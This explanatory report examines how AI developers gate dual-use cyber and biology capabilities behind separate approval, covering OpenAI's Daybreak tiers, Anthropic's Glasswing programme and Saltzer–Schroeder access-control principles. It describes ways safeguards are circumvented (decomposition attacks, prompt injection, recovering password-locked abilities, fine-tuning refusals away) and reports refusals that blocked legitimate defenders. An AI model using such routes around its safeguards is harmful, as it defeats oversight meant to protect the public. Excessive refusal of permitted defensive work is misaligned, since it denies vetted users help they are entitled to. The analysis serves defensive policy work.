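# Gating dangerous AI capabilities behind separate authorisation or removable components

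## What is a technical gate on an AI capability, and how does it differ from a promise?

A technical gate on an AI capability is a condition, separate from the user's request, that someone must meet before the capability works. The condition may be an approval that a server looks up, a cryptographic key, or a piece of the model that an operator must load. People are interested in gates because some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A language model that can find flaws in software can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them. A model that is capable in virology can assist a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous.

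A party that promises not to misuse a dangerous AI capability can still misuse it by breaking the promise. A technical gate withholds something the party needs to use the capability, such as a separate authorisation or a removable component, so breaking the promise is not enough.

The wording of a request rarely shows whether the user is legitimate. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask in identical words. A system that sees only the text has to guess, so it will turn away some legitimate users and help some attackers. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. To tell legitimate users from attackers, the system needs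 to know who is asking and why, but it can't verify either from the text because users can lie.

### What developers can change in a model

A language model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network very large amounts of text and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has these files can run and alter the model. Ordinary training spreads the ability to attack software across weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so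 no particular part of the files holds that ability.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, at a fraction of the original cost. Developers use it for refusal training, in which they reward the model for declining harmful requests. Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Both refusal training and filters are behavioural safeguards, which limit what the model says but leave the ability in its weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on research with the firm AE Studio, acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's Claude models work this way.

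Two other methods target the ability itself. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But each training run yields one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants a version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everyone else has to pay for two runs. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to suppress something it has learned. It is much cheaper but, so far, weaker. In the experiments that Anthropic describes, a small amount of fine-tuning easily restored the suppressed knowledge.

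Some models use a mixture of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The basic design does not require each expert to hold one subject, so an ability will not necessarily sit in a single expert that could be removed.

### Four restraints on a model that can write exploits

A developer might have a model that can write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to make it do something its owner did not intend. Security teams write exploits to prove that a flaw is real before they spend effort fixing it. The developer wants to serve these teams and keep intruders out, and it has four kinds of restraint to choose from.

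The developer of a model that can write exploits can make a promise, such as a usage policy that forbids attacks on other people's systems or a public commitment to keep the model in-house. It can add behavioural safeguards, so that the model declines to write exploits and a filter catches any it writes anyway. It can set up a gate that keeps exploit-writing off until a system outside the conversation confirms that the user holds an approval. AI companies already run approval programmes of this sort, called trusted access, which give approved users fewer refusals or a more capable model than the public gets. Or it can remove the component, provided that training has confined the ability to a module, a set of weights kept apart from the rest. The developer can then switch the module off when the model runs (ablation) or delete it from the files (excision).

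| Restraint | What stands in an attacker's way | What stands in a careless employee's way | What stands in the way of a change of company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or usage policy | The risk of a ban or a lawsuit | Memory of the rule | The embarrassment of rewriting it |
| Behavioural safeguard | The search for a wording that gets past refusals and filter | The same safeguard, unless the employee works on an unfiltered copy | A change of settings or a short fine-tuning run |
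| Gate with separate authorisation | The need for a genuine approval, or for an exploit that the check fails to recognise | A second person or system that has to agree | Whoever holds the second key; nobody, if the company holds both |
| Removal of the component | The cost of teaching the model the ability again | The absence of the ability from the copy at hand | The same cost, unless the company has kept a spare copy of the module |

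A promise can have some value. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on controlling access to shared computers, that contracts or an external code of ethics sometimes protect information well enough. They were stricter about mechanisms that a user can bypass on purpose, which they considered very useful against mistakes but of little value against a deliberate attempt.

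Behavioural safeguards fall somewhere between a promise and a technical gate, since getting past them takes skill, but an attacker can usually try more than once. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) reports that prompt-injection attacks, which hide instructions in text that a model reads, succeeded less often as 2025 went on, but that sophisticated attackers with 10 attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Newer safeguards may do better, but even a better filter would have no sure way to identify the person typing.

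A gate improves on this only if its condition is really separate from the request. Researchers have fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret password. According to *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), a few demonstrations are enough to recover the locked abilities. The password is part of the request and the full ability remains in the weights, so a password lock is closer to a behavioural safeguard with a secret exception than to a gate. The paper distinguishes two other approaches, modular components and shared weights that encode several recoverable behaviours, both of which move the control out of the prompt.

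The closest evidence on removal comes from data filtering, which also leaves a model without the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that taking harmful examples out of the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some beneficial abilities. That loss matters for the exploit writer because writing an exploit draws largely on ordinary skill at reading and debugging code. Anthropic lists as an open problem that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

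The four restraints differ least in the last column of the table, because a developer that holds the weights, the filter, the list of approvals and the spare module can decide on its own to undo any of them. How long this takes and how many people have to take part vary by restraint.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

The case for gates rests on two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights they handle. Because the reservation agent can't print that list, a police request for it has to go to the right level of management.

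Language models almost never work this way. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, point out that developers serve everybody from one model behind one access point. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech therefore uses the same weights, with the same ability to write exploits, as a professional security tester. Under least privilege, each would get a capability profile, the set of capabilities switched on for a given user or deployment.

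Separation of privilege means that a lock that requires two keys is safer than a lock that requires one, provided that different parties hold the keys. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham and mention bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. When different parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. This protects against an employee's accident, an attacker's deception and management breaking its word. Least privilege does not protect against the last of these, because it limits how much access each user gets without specifying who decides.

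A developer can easily satisfy one principle and not the other. Suppose it approves security teams one by one and switches on exploit-writing only for them. Its customers now have least privilege, but the developer can still approve anyone, including its own staff, whenever it likes. Saltzer and Schroeder call a control "discretionary" if the creator of the protected object may change it, and an approval programme that a developer runs for its own model is discretionary in this sense.

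They also describe a prescript, which is weaker than a second key. It is a rule that a person must follow before getting access, so that somebody has a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. For example, a colleague might have to countersign an internal form. A prescript discourages abuse without making it impossible.

Rauba and colleagues divide control over a running model into signals (what the system measures about a request and its sender), a decision rule that turns the signals into a level of privilege, and an enforcer that applies this level to the model's computation. In this scheme, a second key normally applies at the decision step. It adds little protection if the first key-holder can edit the rule afterwards or run the model without the enforcer.

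### Where the adversary stands

The strength of a lock depends on the attacker's situation. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second can try them all in less than half a second. Gates on AI models likewise need to be judged separately in three situations.

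In one case, the adversary can only send requests, like an ordinary customer who types into a website or connects a program to the developer's servers. Most research on gating inside a model assumes this. For example, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, assume that users see only the outputs at their own level of access, that a gateway has established who they are, and that nobody tampers with the weights. They state that their gates do not withstand changes to the weights. The assumption does not always fit practice, since some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives them more access than sending requests but less than holding the files.

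Even here, a gate controls only the release of an output. An approved security tester can pass an exploit to someone without approval, and two users with different approvals can combine what they receive. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder treated controlling information after its release as a separate, more demanding goal, and found that mechanisms for it were rare and incomplete.

An adversary who holds a model's weights can fine-tune refusals away, delete the code that runs a filter, and avoid an approval check on the developer's server by running the model on another machine. Any remaining protection has to be in the files themselves, which must either lack the capability or not work properly without a key. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published weights, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them once they are public. Thieves could also take the weights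 of closed models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Finally, the gate may need to restrain whoever runs the system, such as the developer or a government agency with its own copy of the model. This party has administrator rights, so it doesn't need a trick to get past the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem with a user named O'Hara and a file X. Finding out whether O'Hara can access the file means checking whether he has permission, whether he may change the permissions, whether he may change who may change them, and so on. For a developer and its own model, this chain normally ends inside the company, but a gate restrains the developer only if the chain ends with someone else.

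### What to ask of a gate

If the team that wants the capability also maintains the list of approvals, it holds both keys. It is better for a separate department to hold the second key, and better still for an outside body to hold it, at least where the gate is meant to restrain the developer. Whoever holds the second key should also be able to revoke an approval. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that revocation forces a choice between letting a user finish work already under way and cutting access at once, which may cause severe disruption. The same choice would arise with an AI system halfway through a long security test.

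The next question is whether the gate fails closed, meaning that it denies access whenever the authorisation is missing or malformed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this design, which they called fail-safe defaults, because it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a system that works by granting permission tends to lock out someone entitled to enter, who will complain, whereas a mistake in a system that excludes what it recognises as forbidden, as a filter does, tends to let someone in, possibly without anyone noticing.

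Some designs combine the two. Wybitul proposes refusing requests in sensitive categories by default and opening each category to users with suitable credentials, such as an identity check for gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate for viral surface proteins. The credential check fails closed, but it runs only after a classifier has flagged the output as belonging to a sensitive category, so any output the classifier misses goes through unchecked. Wybitul also sketches a version in which the knowledge sits in a separate expert module, and activating that module triggers the check. An attacker who kept the module from activating would then lose the knowledge along with the check. Wybitul presents this as a theoretical idea that still needs testing.

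It also matters what the model can still do when access is denied. Vanagas and colleagues call a control a gate only if it removes the capability from the model's computation. If it withholds the output but leaves the capability in place, they call it a filter. In the wider sense, a gate is any separate condition on use, including an approval check in front of an unchanged model. A low score on an exploit-writing test does not distinguish a gate from a filter, because the model's internal state may still contain an answer that the model fails to give. Vanagas and colleagues therefore train a probe, a small program that tries to read the correct answer from that internal state. A model barred from writing exploits may also be deliberately left able to explain a flaw, describe a program's memory layout and correct faulty code, and a patient attacker might combine this help to build an exploit.

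Saltzer and Schroeder held that a protection mechanism should depend on the secrecy of its keys, not of its design, so that many reviewers can examine it without weakening it. Publishing the design of a gate on an AI model is probably not enough to let outsiders check it, since they also have to know that the model in service matches the design. Sending the model requests does not help much. Vanagas and colleagues tried to detect a disguised filter using only requests, by adding a second restriction on top of the first and looking for abilities that came back. On the data they had used to choose the restrictions, the returning abilities correlated closely with the probe's readings (0.88). On new data the correlation disappeared, and they reported the test as a failure.

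## How do AI companies put dangerous capabilities behind separate approval?

AI companies that gate a capability today do so on their own servers, which check a record of what the company has approved for each customer before loosening safeguards or running a restricted model. The example with the most public detail is Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. Its approval programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Approved users get fewer refusals on security work, and Red customers can also use models OpenAI trained specially for that work. Anthropic runs a similar programme for its Claude models and in June 2026 announced plans for another in biology.

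### One request through Daybreak

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for administrators, includes a test request that a newly approved company can use to check its access. The request is for a working exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a publicly documented flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. If the company's access is working, the model may produce a demonstration that runs only on the tester's own machine, where the attack succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the patched one. If not, the model may decline and offer a tool that checks for the flaw instead.

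To get the exploit it was refused, the company starts with an intake form. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then emails the company's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI runs its own checks on eligibility and suitability. OpenAI may ask what security expertise the company has and what work it plans to do. If OpenAI approves the company, which buying a contract does not guarantee, it confirms the tier and which users, models and projects the approval covers.

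Approval doesn't give the company's employees access by itself, because every Daybreak control is off by default. The owner of the company's workspace has to switch Daybreak on for particular roles before people can use it through ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For programs that use the API, OpenAI's interface for software, an owner of the company's API organisation has to switch it on for a particular project, and owning only the project isn't enough. For the employee, this is separation of privilege, because getting the exploit requires the agreement of both OpenAI and the employer. The employer can't switch on more than OpenAI has approved.

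Users also choose which safeguards apply to each request. The Codex app has a Daybreak toggle, which is off by default, and API requests carry a setting that selects Blue, Red or standard safeguards. Because the person sending the request controls this setting, it doesn't add a second approval. It does help prevent mistakes, since a company with Red approval can still run work unrelated to exploits under standard safeguards.

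OpenAI separately approves Red customers for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest security model, and verifies their security setup before they can use it. By default, API requests must also come from a network address on an allowlist, so a thief who copied a customer's API key would also have to send requests from that customer's network. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain generally also have to set up a system called Private Safety Processing. The model may still refuse a request that passes all these checks.

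### Individuals and outside customers

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although some have Red access as an exception. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They also need a physical security key, a small device that connects to a computer or phone to prove the owner's identity when signing in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret cannot leave the device, and the key must supply signed information about its model so that OpenAI can verify it. Applicants who meet these requirements then go through an identity check, but passing it does not guarantee approval.

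The identity check is meant to keep out applicants who lie about who they are, and the key is meant to keep out anyone who takes over an honest applicant's account. A user who turns off the account security or removes the key can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check. OpenAI can also withdraw approval on its own initiative, as it did for some individual Blue accounts after finding a fault in its verification process.

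OpenAI can also vet an organisation instead of each individual, and the organisation then chooses which employees may use Daybreak. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so that employees enter through the company's login system. But an API key belongs to a project, and either a person or a program can use it. The customer is therefore largely responsible for checking who is behind a request. This arrangement is sensible for a bank with a security department but weaker for a customer that is careless about who has its keys.

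OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from passing access on to their own clients or building it into a product. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate arrangement for security firms that serve other organisations. Approved partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, may use the models in their products and services, but their clients do not get access to the underlying model. A client can receive a list of flaws and fixes without being able to ask the model for anything else. The partner decides which of the model's outputs clients receive, so OpenAI depends on the partner's judgement as well as its security.

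### What each tier unlocks

This table shows the rules on OpenAI's help page at the end of November 2026. "Reduced refusals" means that some of the usual blocks on security work no longer apply, though the model can still refuse requests.

| Level | Who can get it | General-purpose models | Specialised security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone with access to the model | Standard safeguards | None |
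| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models; normally standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Reduced refusals on all the supported models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-5.5-Cyber only for customers who already have it |
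| Red with GPT-6 Cyber approval | Red organisations that OpenAI has approved for this model | As for Red | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

OpenAI intends the standard level for routine work such as reviewing and patching code, Blue for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Red for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Even with Red turned on, a user has to name a security model in the request to select it, and naming the model does not grant access to it.

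Blue unlocks less on the newer models. A defender with only Blue approval gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. Requiring more than Blue for the newer model makes sense if it could do more damage.

The "normally" in the table has one exception. On GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, a Blue user can get reduced refusals if their organisation has Red approval. Before OpenAI introduced this exception in late November, only Red users could get reduced refusals on these models, and OpenAI has kept that stricter rule for the GPT-6.2 models. Two people with the same Blue access can now get different answers from Astra because they have different employers, which departs slightly from least privilege.

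### A change in what happens when nobody chooses

Until GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model, an API request from an approved project ran at the highest Daybreak tier available if the request left out the setting. From Terra onwards, OpenAI applies standard safeguards when the setting is missing.

Suppose a Red customer has a program that summarises incoming bug reports every night, and its author has never heard of Daybreak. If the program runs in a project with Red switched on, the old default gives it reduced refusals it does not need. An attacker who hides instructions in a bug report would then reach a model that is more willing to write exploits. Under the new default, the program gets the ordinary safeguards unless someone asks for looser ones.

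Approved users who forget the setting can still be refused. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI already advises Red customers who keep getting refusals from Terra to check whether they selected Daybreak for the request. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this sort of complaint from a system with fail-safe defaults.

The change has two limits. Earlier models keep their old behaviour in some places, including products without a toggle, so a company that uses several models can't assume that a missing authorisation has the same effect everywhere. Also, a request without authorisation falls back to the standard safeguards, which restrict the model's behaviour but don't remove the ability from the model.

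### How the programme grew

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning to reserve its latest models' security uses for known partners, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By June, it offered three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. OpenAI introduced the names Blue and Red on 10 August, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers in November. OpenAI rated this model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own risk framework, and rated its predecessor one level lower.

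OpenAI's access controls became more specific over these months. In June, a customer was supposed to set aside a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November, its owners could choose individual projects and roles, and users could choose individual requests, so a company no longer has to give all its staff a capability that only some of them need.

### One Claude model under two names

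Anthropic started with a simpler rule that gave the general public no access. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it for defensive work, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, subject to security requirements.

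Withholding the whole model is a strong restraint on outsiders, because they can't send it requests and so have no filter to trick. But it also blocks harmless uses. Mythos Preview was good at ordinary programming too, and people who wanted it for that couldn't use it.

Later in June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is the public version. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. The older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5 is the version for approved users, with safeguards lifted in some areas. The members of Project Glasswing received it without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic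 planned to widen access in consultation with the US government.

A Fable user refactoring a payroll system and a Mythos user looking for security holes in a browser are therefore running the same weights. Approval determines whether the classifiers can block a user's requests. This let Anthropic sell the model's general abilities to everyone, but it also put the dangerous abilities on the same servers as the public product, where the classifiers must keep the public from using them.

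By October, Anthropic's arrangements looked more like OpenAI's. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, according to an update to its Glasswing page. Security professionals apply through the program for less restrictive classifiers. Each tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access.

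### Approval for biology

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5 it decided that this might no longer be enough, partly because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, the models had to predict how genetic changes to adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells, would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The results for the candidates tested were unpublished. Without specific training for the task, the Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. People could use this ability to design better gene therapies or a dangerous virus.

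Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and admitted that this would affect harmless requests too. Its remedy was a trusted access programme that would let a small number of researchers from various life-science organisations use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. Glasswing members have the opposite need. A browser maker's security team, for example, needs the model's cybersecurity capabilities but not its help with designing biological viruses.

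The two programmes give the same model two sets of capabilities, which is closer to least privilege than a single approval for everything. They also show why developers tend to pair a strict default with an approval programme. A filter that blocks only flagrant weapons questions affects few honest scientists, so few need an exemption. If the filter blocks most biology questions, a developer that offers no exemption gives up much of the model's value to medicine.

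### Filter, refusal training or a different model

In these programmes, a company can give a user "access" by removing a filter, changing how readily the model refuses, or running a different model. An attacker faces a different problem in each case.

Removing a filter for approved users is the simplest method, because the model itself doesn't change. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in this way. When OpenAI introduced the Blue tier of GPT-5.6 Sol, it likewise removed the system that screened security requests before they reached the model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* accordingly identifies the Blue model as the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can easily lift such a filter for one customer and restore it the next day. But the model behind the filter has the same abilities for everyone, so an unapproved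 user who words a request so that it gets past the filter receives much the same help as an approved one.

Refusal training is harder to switch on or off because it is in the weights. Even after Blue removed the filter, GPT-5.6 Sol declined some requests, such as testing the defences of live systems. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a tool to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt cookies from the Chrome browser. Sol refused with and without Blue, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. For advanced security requests, the filter was not the main obstacle. On a set that OpenAI compiled itself, Blue raised the share that Sol completed only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

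OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can be adjusted, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). For users it has flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI can make the model decline a wider range of dual-use requests. Daybreak instead starts with the tighter setting and loosens it for approved users. Astra's approach depends on accurate flagging, so an attacker who has not yet done anything suspicious gets the looser default.

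Red customers can use a different model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the corresponding page for developers, points to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to perform better on some security tasks. The server decides which model runs, so a user can't get access to GPT-5.6-Cyber by prompting Sol. Of the three changes, this comes closest to what Vanagas and colleagues call a gate, because an unapproved user's request never reaches the restricted weights.

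How much protection separate approval adds depends on what the public model can already do. OpenAI compared Sol, its public model, with GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. Sol with Blue access did best at the standard limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber was ahead on ExploitGym, an easier test that also involves turning known flaws into working exploits. Reserving GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red customers therefore withholds its extra training and lower rate of refusal, but much of the exploit-writing skill is already in Sol, which the public uses behind a filter.

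Anthropic's fallback also changes the model, switching to the weaker Opus 4.8, but only when a classifier flags the request. If the classifier misses an attacker's request, Fable 5 answers it with its full capabilities. The safeguard is therefore only as reliable as the classifier, even though it uses two models.

### Matching a credential to the answer

Wybitul's 2025 proposal would make approvals narrower than any of these programmes do by tying each sensitive category of output to its own credential. A user proves once that they hold a credential, such as a biosafety certificate, and the developer attaches it to their account. A classifier then categorises each answer the model writes, and the system releases a sensitive answer only if the account has the matching credential. Users without credentials can still use the model for everything else.

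The check examines the answer rather than the question, so it gives some protection against decomposition attacks as long as the partial answers still belong to a sensitive category. If each one looks like textbook biology, the classifier has no basis for flagging it.

Daybreak is coarser. OpenAI asks applicants what work they plan to do, but the safeguards depend largely on the tier it places them in. A Blue user who analyses malware and another who validates patches get the same reduction in refusals. Anthropic's biology programme separates biology from cybersecurity, but it lifts the biology safeguards all together, whereas Wybitul would require different credentials for different topics within biology.

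Finer categories are harder to set up, because someone has to define them, train a classifier to tell them apart and decide which credential is good enough for each. Qualified researchers without the right paperwork still can't get access. Wybitul's paper is a conceptual proposal, so it can't show how often a real classifier would put an answer in the wrong category. An outside body could issue some of the credentials, which is an advantage over Daybreak, where OpenAI itself decides whom to trust, even though Persona helps verify them.

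A general credential doesn't show that a user may attack a particular system. A penetration tester with an excellent record can still point the model at a network whose owner never agreed to a test. Daybreak users must promise to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI monitors their use. International Business Times reported that, for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. Such a check could stop an approved tester who goes beyond the agreed targets, as long as OpenAI has an accurate record of those targets.

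## What does the record of these approval systems show so far?

Approval clearly changes what a model will do for a user. There is much less evidence on whether it keeps attackers out, because most published figures come from the developers and measure how their models perform.

### Measurements by access tier

The clearest comparison between tiers so far is OpenAI's August 2026 test of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none, with or without Blue access. The older restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. Security teams that had passed OpenAI's vetting could therefore expect about four in ten such requests to fail with that model, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

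These figures measure whether a model complies more than how skilled it is, and only for the most sensitive work. OpenAI intends Blue for tasks such as malware analysis, and a test about exploit chains would not detect any improvement there. Sol's low score also doesn't show how well it resists an attacker. The prompt about Chrome cookies asks outright for the tool, whereas a real attacker would reword a refused request or split it up. An attacker with Red approval wouldn't need to do either, since GPT-5.6-Cyber would presumably comply as readily as it does for an honest tester.

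GPT-5.6-Cyber was more willing than Sol to help with security tasks, but not always more capable. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. GPT-6 Cyber seems to have a clearer lead over the general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even where Astra does not refuse (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026). OpenAI scored it at 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). If these results hold up, restricting GPT-6 Cyber denies the public a model that is more capable at security tasks as well as more willing to help with them.

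Outside testing shows how much skill remains in the general-purpose models. The British government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The hardest of the ranges the institute built next, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

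The institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for this test, so the result doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. It does show that a user without approval who got past them would have a model that can break into a fairly secure network without human help.

### What the restricted models have found

The best evidence that these models help defenders is the number of flaws they have found. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on many servers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown, and that the total was more than five times what researchers achieved with Sol in July.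 The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it.

The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is roughly $1,300 per flaw, a low price for a defender or for an attacker who had the same access.

Outsiders have confirmed part of this. Mozilla rated the severity of the Firefox flaws itself, and one of its senior engineers publicly credited the model. Google fixed a serious flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber had helped find in Chrome's V8 engine. Accounts differ on how many of the flaws found in the newer work have been fixed. Johnson writes that the software's owners have patched all of them, whereas Help Net Security says Mozilla has released fixes for many of those in Firefox.

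However, OpenAI's own staff did most of this work, so it shows what the models can do for their developer, which needed no approval programme to use them. There is less evidence from customers, and it consists largely of endorsements. In OpenAI's August announcement, for example, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for some work that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so such statements don't show how typical the experience was.

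### The reported access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the month Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, Bloomberg cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model. The next day Anthropic confirmed it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The users reportedly got in through the systems of an outside vendor, one of a small number that help Anthropic develop its models. Anthropic said it had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

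Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating but did not confirm a breach, so the case is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. If the report is right, the failure was in a supplier's access control, not in the vetting of Glasswing members. Contractors and employees also need access to the model for their work, so a developer that vets every customer carefully can still let unauthorised users in if that access is poorly secured.

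Anthropic's answer also leaves the main worry in place. Project Glasswing protected the public by limiting who could send requests to Mythos Preview, so an intruder who can send requests has bypassed that protection, even if Anthropic's own systems are untouched. But the developer can cut off that access once it finds out, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the weights.

### Refusals that blocked defenders

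Defenders have complained about refusals throughout the year. When OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI conceded that the filters on its public models could block legitimate defensive work. Neither gave figures for ordinary use, so it's hard to tell whether refusals were a frequent problem.

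Complaints have continued despite approval. The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with the guardrails removed.

This objection is serious because a gate on one company's model doesn't restrict someone who uses another. How much that matters depends on the difference in capability between the models. If the best open-weight models are far behind, a defender with a partly restricted leading model is probably still better off. But when the leading model refuses a task, it gives the defender no help with it, while the attacker's weaker model will at least attempt it. The capability gap can also vary by type of work, so a developer could reasonably loosen its safeguards first where attackers already have good alternatives.

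OpenAI has moved somewhat in this direction. Shao reports that in November it was extending early testing of Astra for defensive work to more organisations and individual researchers through Blue.

### Narrow or broad release

Anthropic argued that a narrow release would let a few organisations use Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences before attackers obtained a similar model. In August, OpenAI argued that it was crucial to get the best models to trusted defenders everywhere, despite the risks of running them with reduced safeguards, because it expected attackers to use AI at great speed and scale.

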